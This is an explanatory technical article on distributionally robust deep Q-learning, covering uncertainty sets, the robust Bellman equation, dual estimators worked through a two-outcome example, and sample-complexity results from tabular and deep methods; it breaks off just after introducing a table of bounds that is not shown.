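# Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning: Neural Estimation of Worst-Case Dynamics and Its Test Record

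## What is a distributionally robust Q-network meant to withstand?

Distributionally robust deep Q-learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Standard methods train the agent to collect the most reward in its training environment and assume that it will later work in the same environment. Distributionally robust methods instead train the agent to maximise the reward it would still collect if the environment responded to its actions less favourably than in training, within a limit that the designer sets beforehand.

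A distributionally robust Q-network should withstand a change in the dynamics, meaning how likely each next state is after a given action. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) gives the examples of autonomous driving, where bad weather reduces the road's grip, and healthcare, where the patient population drifts away from the one in the training data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a simulator of a mobile robot can differ from the real robot in friction, mass, sensor noise and the delay between command and movement.

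### The Q-function and the deep Q-network

The usual mathematical model of the task is the Markov decision process. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) define it in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so if no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

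A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-function of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted total of rewards when the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. The best achievable Q-function, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\max_{b} Q^*(s',b)\Big].$$

The value of an action, $Q^*$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. Once $Q^*$ is known, the agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

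The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator, which takes any guess at the Q-function and returns a new one. This operator is a contraction, meaning that if two guesses differ by at most $d$ across all states and actions, their updates differ by at most $\gamma d$. Repeated application therefore converges to $Q^*$ from any starting guess. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 applications shrink the initial error to a hundredth.

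This procedure needs the transition probabilities, which an agent rarely has. Q-learning does without them. After each observed step from $s$ to $s'$, it moves the stored value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target built from that one observation:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\Big).$$

A single target can be far from the true value, but over many visits to the same state and action, the targets average to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the current guess. In *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2024) stress that Q-learning relies on this property, which the robust version loses.

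A table with one entry per state and action is out of the question when the state consists of several continuous measurements. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network $Q_\theta$ that takes in the state and outputs a value for each action. Two devices keep the training stable. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and the algorithm trains on random batches from it, so that successive updates do not all come from the same stretch of experience. A target network, which is a copy of the Q-network with older parameters $\bar\theta$, computes the targets; because the algorithm refreshes the copy only now and then, the targets hold still while the Q-network moves towards them. Training minimises the squared gap between the two:

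$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_{\bar\theta}(s'_i,b) - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2,$$

where $B$ is the size of the batch. Every next state $s'_i$ in this formula comes from the training environment, and so the values that the network learns are values for that environment only.

### A cart whose motor weakens

CartPole, a standard test task, shows what can go wrong. A pole stands on a cart that moves along a track. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It earns one point for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart runs off the track.

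Suppose the agent trains with the motor at full force, and the motor later delivers only half that force. When the pole leans right, the network's estimate for a push to the right does not change, because it still rests on recorded transitions in which that push brought the pole back. With the weaker motor, the same push leaves the pole leaning further, and the pole soon reaches an angle from which no series of pushes can recover it. A policy that corrected earlier and kept the pole closer to upright might have coped, but training gave the agent no reason to prefer one, because early and late corrections can earn the same number of points at full force.

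Liang and colleagues ran this kind of test by lowering the force of the push in CartPole and cutting the landing craft's engine power in LunarLander. Ordinary DQN deteriorated significantly even under slight perturbations. Panaganti and colleagues varied the same CartPole parameter and also found that DQN did worse than their robust method. The robust approach is for cases where nobody knows the change in advance, or where no data from the changed environment exist. An engineer who knew the new motor strength could retrain the agent instead.

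### The worst case inside the Bellman equation

The environment that produces the training data is the nominal environment, with transition probabilities $P^\circ$. It may be a simulator, a physical system or the source of a recorded dataset. Around it the designer places an uncertainty set (some authors call it an ambiguity set), which contains every transition distribution within a stated distance of the nominal one:

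$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \{P : D(P, P^\circ_{s,a}) \le \rho\}.$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between probability distributions, and the radius $\rho$ sets the size of the set. For distances based on how much probability must move between states and how far, the radius is usually written $\varepsilon$. A larger radius admits environments further from the centre of the set and leads to more cautious behaviour.

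Each state and action has its own such set, and the uncertainty set for the whole environment consists of all ways of picking one member from each. This property, called rectangularity, means that the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for any other.

The robust Q-function then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\Big[\max_{b} Q^*(s',b)\Big].$$

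The only new element is the inner minimum. For the state and action in question, it runs through all the next-state distributions in the set, works out the average value of the next state under each, and keeps the lowest average. (Strictly it is an infimum, since a set need not contain a distribution that attains the lowest value.)

An invented example shows how taking the minimum can change a decision. In some state, action A leads with probability 0.9 to a next state worth 90 and with probability 0.1 to one worth 10. Action B leads with the same probabilities to next states worth 80 and 60. The immediate rewards are equal. The expected next-state value is 82 for A and 78 for B, so ordinary Q-learning chooses A. Now suppose the uncertainty set contains every distribution that shifts up to 0.2 of the probability between an action's two outcomes. The worst distribution shifts the full 0.2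 to the poorer outcome. A's value falls to $0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 10 = 66$ and B's to $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 60 = 74$, so the robust choice is B, which on the cart would be the early correction. Compared with A, B's expected value is 4 points lower in the nominal environment and 8 points higher in the worst one.

The right-hand side of the robust equation defines the robust Bellman operator, which is still a contraction with the same factor $\gamma$. If two guesses at the Q-function differ by at most $d$ everywhere, the average next value differs by at most $d$ under every distribution in the set, so the two minima over the set also differ by at most $d$. Discounting then shrinks the gap to at most $\gamma d$. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore leads to a single robust Q-function, as quickly as in the ordinary case. The argument carries over to continuous states, and *Distributionally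 Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) proves the result for bounded, continuous Q-functions and an uncertainty set based on optimal transport. The result applies to the exact operator, and the paper treats it separately from the neural-network training that approximates it.

The exact operator is hard to use because the learner's data are limited. Panaganti and colleagues point out that the learner has samples only from the nominal environment, while the minimum is taken over environments from which it has none. Ghosh and colleagues add that the agent may seldom or never visit the states that matter most in the worst case during training. On the cart, these are the steep angles, and an agent that balances well at full force collects little experience of them.

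The uncertainty set covers only transitions, and most of this work assumes that the reward function is known and correct. Panaganti and colleagues remark that one could treat uncertain rewards similarly, with heavier notation, but an agent trained with the equation above has no protection against a reward function that measures the wrong thing.

### What rectangularity costs

When a motor runs at half strength, a single number, the force, determines how every transition of the cart differs from the nominal one. A rectangular set removes this link between transitions because it lets them vary independently for each state and action. The smallest such set that contains the cart at every force between half and full must therefore also contain a cart whose pushes are weak to the left and strong to the right, and a cart whose motor fades exactly at the angles where the pole is about to fall. A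 weak push does the most harm at some states, and a strong push does the most harm at others because it overshoots. The minimum over the set takes the more harmful push in each case, which no real motor would do.

If the uncertainty set contains all the carts with a fixed weaker motor, then the robust value of a policy is at most its value on the worst of those carts, and usually lower. The robust value is therefore a lower bound, though it may be well below the policy's value on any cart that could exist. A policy that maximises this bound may give up return on every real cart to do better on an impossible one. The size of this loss depends on the task and the radius. The bound also holds only for changes inside the set, and whether a given weak motor falls inside depends on the distance and the radius.

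Some real changes, such as a patch of ice on one stretch of road, do vary from state to state, and assuming independence distorts these less. Lu and colleagues also let the transition distribution change from one time step to the next, as long as each distribution stays within its set, and the robust Bellman equation keeps the same form.

Researchers accept the extra caution mainly because rectangularity simplifies computation. It splits the search for the worst environment into a separate small problem for each state and action, which allows the minimum to sit inside the Bellman equation. Without it, the worst distribution at one state depends on the choices at all the others. Lu and colleagues note that general robust problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for all of them is known and most computer scientists expect none exists. They also list methods for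 special cases, including sets in which states are independent of one another but actions within a state may be linked. The deep Q-learning methods considered here all assume independence across both states and actions.

### Attacks on observations and distributional reinforcement learning

Much of the literature on robust reinforcement learning concerns a different threat, an attacker who tampers with what the agent observes. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting. The true state evolves as before, and the attacker can only replace the agent's observation with another from a permitted neighbourhood of the true state. On the cart, the sensor might report that the pole leans by one degree when it leans by three, but the motor would keep its full strength.

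The two problems need different remedies. Li and colleagues consider only attacks that leave the best action unchanged, and argue that this restriction excludes very few states in complex tasks. They prove that, under this restriction, the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack. According to their analysis, ordinary DQN fails to reach this policy because its training makes the Bellman error small on average (they write the loss with an absolute error instead of a squared one), whereas robustness requires the largest error to be small. Their remedy leaves the Bellman equation unchanged. When the dynamics change, however, the best action can change too, as it did between A and B above, so a distributionally robust method has to alter the equation.

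Distributional reinforcement learning has a similar name but a different purpose. It replaces the single expected value in the Q-function with the whole probability distribution of the return. For a given cart, it might predict that most episodes last 500 steps and a few end after 150. This distribution describes returns in one environment with one set of transition probabilities. An agent can use it to avoid risky actions when it has learned those probabilities correctly, while a distributionally robust agent prepares for the case in which they are wrong. The two approaches share some mathematics, since for many uncertainty sets the worst case depends only on the lower-valued possible next states.

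### From robust dynamic programming to deep networks

Lu and colleagues trace the theory to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which derived the robust Bellman equation for finitely many states and actions. Both papers dealt with planning, where the nominal probabilities and the uncertainty set are known and the task is to compute the best policy. Bäuerle and Glauner (2022) extended the equation to continuous states and actions for a finite number of steps, and Neufeld and colleagues (2023) did so for an infinite number.

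Methods that learn from samples came later, at first using tables. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) and Wang and Zou (2021) developed robust versions of Q-learning. Wang and Zou used a set called R-contamination, in which the next state can be any state with a fixed probability $R$ and otherwise follows the nominal distribution. This keeps the Bellman operator linear in the nominal probabilities, so much of ordinary Q-learning carries over. But the set allows any next state, however improbable under the nominal distribution, which can make the agent too cautious. Liu and colleagues (2022) used a set based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which takes these probabilities into account, but their algorithm needs a simulator that can draw many next states from any chosen state and action.

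Liang and colleagues removed the need for a simulator with DRQ, an algorithm that learns from a single continuous run of experience. They compared it with R-contamination on a small grid where a robot walks to a goal beside a stretch of water. Wind pushes the robot in a random direction with a probability of 0.5 in training and up to 0.9 in testing. The robust policies took longer because they moved away from the water before crossing, but they collected more reward than the ordinary policy, even at the training wind. R-contamination, with the best of several values of $R$, mostly performed about as well as ordinary Q-learning but did worse at wind probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The wind, like the motor, is one number that affects every state, so rectangular uncertainty did not prevent a useful policy here, though a grid this small is weak evidence about larger tasks.

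Theory has also partly settled how much data robust learning needs in the tabular case. Total variation is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. Under this measure, Chi and colleagues report that learning a near-optimal robust policy from a simulator takes no more samples than learning an ordinary one, up to logarithmic factors, and fewer when the radius is large. With the chi-square divergence, it can take far more samples for some radii.

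Deep versions developed alongside this theory. The soft-robust method of Derman and colleagues (2018) trains on data from several environments in the uncertainty set, so it requires a simulator for each, and it came without a guarantee on the result. Panaganti and colleagues' robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) needs only recorded data from the nominal environment. They describe it as the first method of this type with a performance guarantee for arbitrarily large state spaces. Liang and colleagues then built DDRQ, a deep version of DRQ based on DQN. Lu and colleagues modified DQN's targets for continuous state spaces to create robust DQN (RDQN). At the end of 2025, Ghosh and colleagues presented an algorithm that starts without any data and uses its worst-case estimate to guide exploration.

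## How can the worst case be estimated from samples?

Liang and colleagues, like most others in the field, estimate the worst case using duality, a standard tool of optimisation. It replaces the search over distributions in the uncertainty set with a search over a single number. The resulting formula contains only averages under the nominal distribution, which the learner can estimate because its samples come from the nominal environment. An alternative is importance sampling, which reweights those samples to represent another distribution in the set. Liang and colleagues decide against it because of its high variance, and the learner would also have infinitely many distributions to try.

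Every formula can be checked by hand on a small example. An action leads to a next state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.1, so the mean is 9. The uncertainty set has radius 0.1. Since there are only two outcomes, the probability $q$ of the bad one determines the whole distribution, and the expected next value is $10(1-q)$. The worst case is therefore the largest $q$ that the uncertainty set allows.

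### How duality removes the search

Let $V(s') = \max_b Q(s',b)$ stand for the value of the next state. The task is to minimise $\mathbb{E}_P[V(s')]$ over all $P$ with $D(P,P^\circ) \le \rho$. Instead of enforcing this limit, one can charge for distance at a rate $\lambda \ge 0$ and let $P$ range over all distributions:

$$\min_{P}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] + \lambda\,\big(D(P,P^\circ)-\rho\big)\Big\}.$$

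Inside the uncertainty set, the added term is zero or negative, so this minimum cannot exceed the true worst case. Every $\lambda$ thus gives a lower bound, and the dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ with the highest bound. The uncertainty sets considered here are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members, and for them the highest lower bound equals the worst case.

The version with a penalty is easier to solve because the common divergences are sums with one term per next state. Calculus then gives the best probability for each next state separately, and substituting these probabilities leaves an average under $P^\circ$. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 adds a second unknown, but algebra removes one of the two, and the one that remains is the dual variable. Each state-action pair needs its own dual variable because each has its own uncertainty set.

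A poorly chosen dual variable therefore makes the estimated value too low, never too high, as long as the averages in the formula are exact. When the averages come from few samples, the estimate can also be too high.

### R-contamination and total variation

R-contamination needs no dual variable, because the worst use of the probability $R$ is always to put all of it on the state with the lowest value:

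$$(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{P^\circ}[V(s')] + R\,\min_{s}V(s).$$

In the example this is $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 8.1$.

Under total variation, the worst distribution takes a probability of $\rho$ away from the most valuable next states and gives it to the least valuable state. The dual formula is

$$\max_{\eta}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P^\circ}\big[\min(V(s'),\eta)\big] - \rho\,\big(\eta - \min_{s}V(s)\big)\Big\}.$$

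Here the dual variable $\eta$ is a cap on the next value. The worst distribution removes all probability from next states worth more than the best cap and none from those worth less. For a cap between 0 and 10, the expression in the example equals $0.9\eta - 0.1\eta = 0.8\eta$, which rises with $\eta$. Above 10 it equals $9 - 0.1\eta$, which falls, so the best cap is 10 and the worst case is 8.0. The direct calculation gives the same result, since moving 0.1 of probability raises $q$ from 0.1 to 0.2.

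R-contamination gives a slightly higher value than total variation at the same radius because it takes probability proportionally from all next states, including the worst, whereas total variation takes it only from those with the highest values.

Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, list the duals for total variation, chi-square and KL, but their total variation formula has a penalty of $\rho/2$ instead of $\rho$. A penalty of $\rho/2$ fits a radius measured by the full sum of absolute differences in probability, but their definition uses half that sum. Under their definition, the formula would give 8.5 in the example, but the set contains a distribution with a value of 8.0, so 8.5 cannot be the minimum.

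### Chi-square and the Cressie-Read family

Total variation, chi-square and KL all belong to the f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio $w(s') = P(s')/P^\circ(s')$ and average some function $f$ of it under the nominal distribution. Liang and colleagues work with the Cressie-Read family, in which a single parameter $k$ selects the function:

$$D_k(P,P^\circ) = \mathbb{E}_{P^\circ}\big[f_k(w(s'))\big], \qquad f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}.$$

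Setting $k=2$ gives $f_2(t) = (t-1)^2/2$, so the chi-square divergence is half the mean squared deviation of the ratio from 1. As $k$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL. (Their paper prints the ratio upside down; the dual formula below fits the direction given here.) For the whole family the worst case equals

$$\max_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta - c_k\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P^\circ}\big[(\eta - V(s'))_+^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}\Big\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}, \quad c_k = \big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k},$$

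where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

For chi-square, $k_* = 2$ and $c_2 = \sqrt{1+2\rho}$, which is $\sqrt{1.2} \approx 1.095$ in the example. Suppose that $\eta$ is above 10. The average inside the root is then

$$0.1\,\eta^2 + 0.9\,(\eta-10)^2 = (\eta-9)^2 + 9,$$

and the quantity to maximise is $\eta - 1.095\sqrt{(\eta-9)^2+9}$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $(\eta-9)^2 = 45$, hence $\eta \approx 15.71$. The root is then $\sqrt{54} \approx 7.35$, and the worst case is $15.71 - 1.095 \times 7.35 \approx 7.66$. For $\eta$ at or below 10, the expression never exceeds 6.54, so this is the maximum.

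A direct calculation gives the same value. If the probability of the bad state rises by $x$, the ratio becomes $1 + x/0.1$ there and $1 - x/0.9$ at the good state. Half the mean squared deviation from 1 is $5.56x^2$, which reaches 0.1 at $x \approx 0.134$. So $q \approx 0.234$, and the value is 7.66.

In the chi-square formula, the dual variable $\eta$ is the reference point for measuring each next state's shortfall, $(\eta - V(s'))_+$, so it can be 15.7 even though no next state is worth more than 10. The worst distribution multiplies each next state's nominal probability by a factor proportional to its shortfall. The shortfalls here are 15.7 and 5.7, and dividing them by their nominal average, 6.7, gives factors of 2.34 and 0.85. The bad state becomes 2.34 times as likely, and the good state keeps 85% of its probability. With a larger radius, $\eta$ moves down towards the next-state values.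 Any next state worth more than $\eta$ would have no shortfall and would lose all its probability, which is why Liang and colleagues describe the method as optimising the lower tail.

When no next state loses all its probability, as in this example, the chi-square worst case simplifies to the mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations, or $9 - 0.447 \times 3 = 7.66$. Wang, Zou and Wang define the divergence without the factor of one-half, which removes the 2 under the root, so the same $\rho$ gives 8.05.

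### Kullback-Leibler

For KL, the function of the ratio is $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, and the divergence comes to $\mathbb{E}_P[\log w(s')]$. Calculus gives a worst distribution proportional to $P^\circ(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of the charge for distance. Substituting it leaves

$$\max_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \Big\{-\alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{P^\circ}\big[e^{-V(s')/\alpha}\big] - \alpha\rho\Big\}.$$

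The dual variable $\alpha$ acts like a temperature. When it is very large, the exponential weights are nearly equal and the first term is close to the ordinary mean. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, nearly all the weight shifts to the lowest reachable value.

In the example, the best $\alpha$ is about 8.81. The average inside the logarithm is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times e^{-10/8.81} \approx 0.389$, the first term is about 8.31, and subtracting $0.1 \times 8.81$ leaves 7.43. Solving $q\log(q/0.1) + (1-q)\log((1-q)/0.9) = 0.1$ directly gives $q \approx 0.257$ and the same worst-case value. The dual variable $\alpha$ is also the rate at which this value falls as the radius grows, so raising the radius from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers it by about $0.01 \times 8.81$, or 0.09.

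| Uncertainty set, radius 0.1 | Worst probability of the bad state | Worst-case value | Best dual variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-contamination | 0.190 | 8.10 | none |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 8.00 | cap of 10 |
| Chi-square | 0.234 | 7.66 | reference point of 15.7 |
| KL | 0.257 | 7.43 | temperature of 8.8 |

The last two rows agree with Liang and colleagues' general remark that, within the Cressie-Read family, a larger $k$ shrinks the set at a given radius and makes the result less conservative. A radius can therefore be interpreted only together with the distance it is measured in.

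The sets also differ in which next states they admit. Chi-square and KL can only reweight next states that already have some nominal probability. If the action led to the state worth 10 every time, both would give a worst case of 10, while total variation and R-contamination could still send 0.1 of the probability to the state worth 0 and would give 9. (Transport distances such as the Sinkhorn distance have a different dual, with a cost for moving probability between states.)

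### Why one transition is not enough

Ordinary Q-learning builds its target from a single observed next state. The obvious robust counterpart is to put that one observation in place of the expectation in the dual formula, which makes it a plug-in estimator. For chi-square, the average of one squared shortfall has that shortfall as its root, and the formula becomes

$$\max_{\eta}\ \big\{\eta - c_2\,(\eta - V(s'))_+\big\}.$$

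This expression rises with $\eta$ until $\eta = V(s')$, then falls because $c_2$ is greater than 1. Its maximum is therefore $V(s')$, whatever the radius. The maximum is also $V(s')$ with KL, because the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave $V(s') - \alpha\rho$, which is largest at $\alpha = 0$.

A single sample places all its probability on one state, so reweighting cannot change the target. In the example, the target would be 10 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth. These targets would average 9, the ordinary mean, so an agent trained on them would be an ordinary Q-learning agent.

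Drawing more next states from the same state and action reduces the error slowly. In the example, the chi-square plug-in estimate averages 8.60 with two samples, 8.32 with four and 8.06 with eight, against a true worst case of 7.66. Much of the remaining error comes from batches that contain no bad outcome. This happens in 43% of batches of eight, and the plug-in estimate is then 10. More generally, maximising over the dual variable after seeing the batch fits it to sampling noise, which raises the average estimate and works against robustness by making the worst case look better than it is.

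### Linear and nonlinear duals

The total variation formula behaves better with single samples because the expectation enters it linearly. For a fixed cap $\eta$, the quantity

$$\min(V(s'),\eta) - \rho\,\big(\eta - \min_{s}V(s)\big)$$

requires one next state, and its average over many next states is exactly the dual objective. At $\eta = 10$ it is 9 when the next state is worth 10 and $-1$ when it is worth 0, and the average is $0.9 \times 9 - 0.1 \times 1 = 8.0$, the correct worst case.

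The cap has to stay the same across samples for this to work. If the learner chose the best cap for each observation, it would always get the R-contamination target, $(1-\rho)V(s') + \rho\min_s V(s)$, and the average would be 8.1. The learner should therefore store the cap $\eta$ and adjust it gradually. After each observation, it raises $\eta$ by a small step times $1-\rho$ if the next value exceeded $\eta$, and otherwise lowers it by the step times $\rho$. These changes balance when the next value exceeds $\eta$ with probability $\rho$. In the example, the cap rises when it is below 10 and falls when it is above 10, so it settles around 10.

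The remaining difficulty is finding the lowest value over all states. A learner that stores values in a table can look it up, but in a large or continuous state space, the state with the lowest value may be one the learner has never seen. Some methods assume a fail state, an absorbing state of value zero that the worst-case dynamics can always reach. If no reward is negative, the minimum is then 0, the penalty becomes $\rho\eta$, and the rest of the objective is an average over observed next states.

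The same treatment does not work for chi-square and KL, even with the right dual variable stored, because their formulas take the square root and the logarithm, respectively, of an expectation. For chi-square at $\eta = 15.71$, the squared shortfall is about 32.6 for the good state and 246.7 for the bad one, with an average of 54. The formula requires the root of this average, 7.35. A learner that takes the root of each squared shortfall before averaging gets 5.71 or 15.71, which average 6.71. It therefore subtracts too little and gets 8.36 instead of 7.66. With KL, taking the logarithm before averaging gives 8.12 instead of 7.43 at the best $\alpha$.

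In their tabular algorithm, DRQ, Liang and colleagues handle the nonlinearity by keeping running averages of the quantities inside the root and applying the root afterwards. The averages change fastest, the dual variable more slowly and the Q-table slowest, so the slower quantities stay nearly constant while the faster ones adjust. They prove that DRQ converges to the robust Q-function from a single continuous run, but give no bound on how many steps it takes.

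### Multilevel Monte Carlo

An earlier remedy keeps the plug-in estimator and cancels its bias. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, do this for KL sets with the help of a simulator. Their idea is easiest to see with the chi-square averages from the example. The plug-in estimate starts at 9 with one sample, and each doubling of the batch corrects it, by $-0.40$, then $-0.28$, then $-0.26$ and so on. The sum of all the corrections takes 9 to the true worst case. No one can compute infinitely many corrections, but a random draw can pick one and scale it up so that the average comes out right. For each state and action, the algorithm takes these steps:

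1. Draw a level $N$ from 0, 1, 2 and so on, where level $n$ has probability $p_n = g(1-g)^n$ for a chosen number $g$ between 0 and 1.
2. Request $2^{N+1}$ next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the plug-in worst case for the full batch, for its even-numbered samples and for its odd-numbered samples. Subtract the average of the two half-batch results from the full-batch result to obtain $\Delta_N$.
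4. Use $V(s'_1) + \Delta_N/p_N$ as the estimate, where $s'_1$ is the first next state in the batch.

On average, $\Delta_N$ equals the correction from $2^N$ to $2^{N+1}$ samples. Dividing by $p_N$ compensates for how rarely the algorithm picks level $N$, so each correction counts fully in the long-run average.

A single estimate can be far off. With $g = 0.6$ and $N = 0$, suppose the chi-square version draws a next state worth 10 and then one worth 0. The full batch gives 2.76 and the two halves average 5, so the estimate is $10 - 2.24/0.6 \approx 6.3$. If the draws come in the opposite order, the estimate is $-3.7$, which is below any value that could occur. Q-learning tolerates such noise because it averages over many updates. For KL, Liu and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and has finite variance, and that Q-learning with it converges to the robust Q-function. They also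 let the reward distribution vary within its own KL set and estimate its worst case in the same way.

The simulator is essential because each update of a table entry needs at least two next states, and sometimes hundreds, from the same state and action. A robot that has just pushed a cart cannot return it to exactly the same position and speed to observe another outcome, and a recorded dataset with continuous states will rarely contain the same state twice.

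The number of samples required is another problem. The expected number per estimate is the sum of $p_n 2^{n+1}$ over all levels, which equals $2g/(2g-1)$ if $g$ is above one half and is infinite otherwise. The convergence proof covers only $g$ below one half, so the expected number is infinite wherever the proof applies. Each update still uses finitely many samples, but rare, enormous batches make the average infinite.

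Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on an inventory problem, where a shop with room for ten items decides how many to order under uncertain demand. They set the KL radius to 1. The ordinary policy restocks to eight items when two or fewer are left, while the robust policy restocks to seven when four or fewer are left. The robust policy had lower costs in the worst of the tested cases, where demand concentrated on five to seven items. The algorithm learned the same robust policy with $g = 0.49$, $0.499$, $0.5$ and $0.6$. It took an average of about 3 million samples at 0.49 and about 0.8 million at 0.6, although the proof does not cover 0.6. Each average is over only five runs, which is few at 0.49, where the expected number of samples is infinite.

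### What later tabular work improved

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, showed that the setting of $g$ not covered by the proof was the better one. They choose $g$ between 1/2 and 3/4. The lower limit keeps the expected batch size finite (six samples per estimate at $g = 0.6$). The upper limit keeps the variance finite by preventing high levels from becoming so rare that dividing by their probability inflates the noise. This gave the first sample complexity bound for a model-free robust method, meaning a number of samples that is enough to bring every entry of the Q-table within a chosen error of the true robust value. Model-free methods update values directly, whereas model-based methods first estimate all transition probabilities. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, a model-based method may have to store 10 million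 probabilities, compared with 10,000 Q-values for a model-free method.

The bound contains a factor $1/p_{\min}^6$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal environment. With $p_{\min} = 0.1$, as in the example, this factor is a million. Some dependence on rare outcomes is unsurprising for KL, since the worst case may put much of its weight on a next state that rarely appears in the samples. The bound also grows as $1/\rho^4$ when the radius $\rho$ shrinks, which makes little sense because the robust problem then approaches the ordinary one.

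Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, removed this growth. They went back from the multilevel estimator to plug-in estimates from batches, and controlled the bias instead of eliminating it. Their bounds do not diverge as the radius goes to zero, and the factor for rare outcomes falls to $1/p_{\min}^3$, which is a thousand in the example. The result holds only if the radius is small compared with $p_{\min}$.

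Wang, Zou and Wang kept the multilevel estimator but capped its level. When the randomly drawn level exceeds the cap, the algorithm uses a simpler estimate that needs few samples. This brings back some bias, which shrinks exponentially as the cap rises. Their algorithm covers total variation, chi-square and KL. Its bounds for total variation and chi-square are the first finite ones among model-free methods, and they do not depend on $p_{\min}$. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses a similar truncated estimator, with KL and chi-square sets, for tasks scored by long-run average reward instead of a discounted total.

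All of these methods still need the simulator, unlike DRQ. On the small windy grid, DRQ approached the correct robust value about as fast as a model-based method, while Liu and colleagues' algorithm converged slowly and stayed well off that value. In the comparison in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025), the only explicit bound from before 2025 for learning from a single run is Yang and colleagues' 2023 bound for chi-square. It grows with the ninth power of $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time the run spends at its least visited state-action pair. The method's error shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$ after $t$ steps, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps, compared with a hundred times for ordinary Q-learning. Jiao and Li attribute the slowness to the dual variable, which has to converge faster than the Q-values.

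### Redirecting samples instead of optimising a dual

Jiao and Li's own algorithm, in a paper revised in October 2026, does not use the dual variable. It applies only to total variation, where the worst distribution moves a probability of $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst one. The learner can imitate this by replacing any observed next state whose value is above a threshold with the lowest-valued state in the table. It keeps states below the threshold and replaces those at the threshold with a probability chosen so that the total amount moved is exactly $\rho$.

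In the example, the threshold is 10. The learner has to move 0.1 of the good outcomes' 0.9 probability to the bad state, so it replaces one in nine good outcomes with that state. Good outcomes then make up $0.9 \times 8/9 = 0.8$ of the edited observations, and the ordinary Q-learning target built from them averages 8.0. If the threshold and replacement probability are correct, a single transition is enough to compute an unbiased target.

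Both have to come from data, and both change as the Q-values change. The algorithm therefore works in stages. In each stage, it holds an earlier value table fixed and finds the threshold for each state and action by bisection, counting how often next values exceed a trial level and then moving the level up or down. The next stage uses the result to edit observations. Because a small error in the threshold can shift a large block of probability, the algorithm keeps a short interval around the threshold and randomises replacement for values inside it. It stores a few additional numbers per state and action.

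The resulting bound is close to that for ordinary Q-learning, and when the radius $\rho$ exceeds $1-\gamma$, its main term is smaller by a factor of $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The best model-based method still needs fewer samples by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at the same discount. Earlier work proved this gap unavoidable for ordinary Q-learning, and Jiao and Li expect the same in the robust case but do not prove it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether, even without robustness, any model-free method can match the best model-based ones in all regimes and keep its memory advantage.

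The table gives the bounds up to constants and logarithmic factors. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\xi$ is the permitted error, and $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is roughly the number of steps after which the run no longer depends on where it started.

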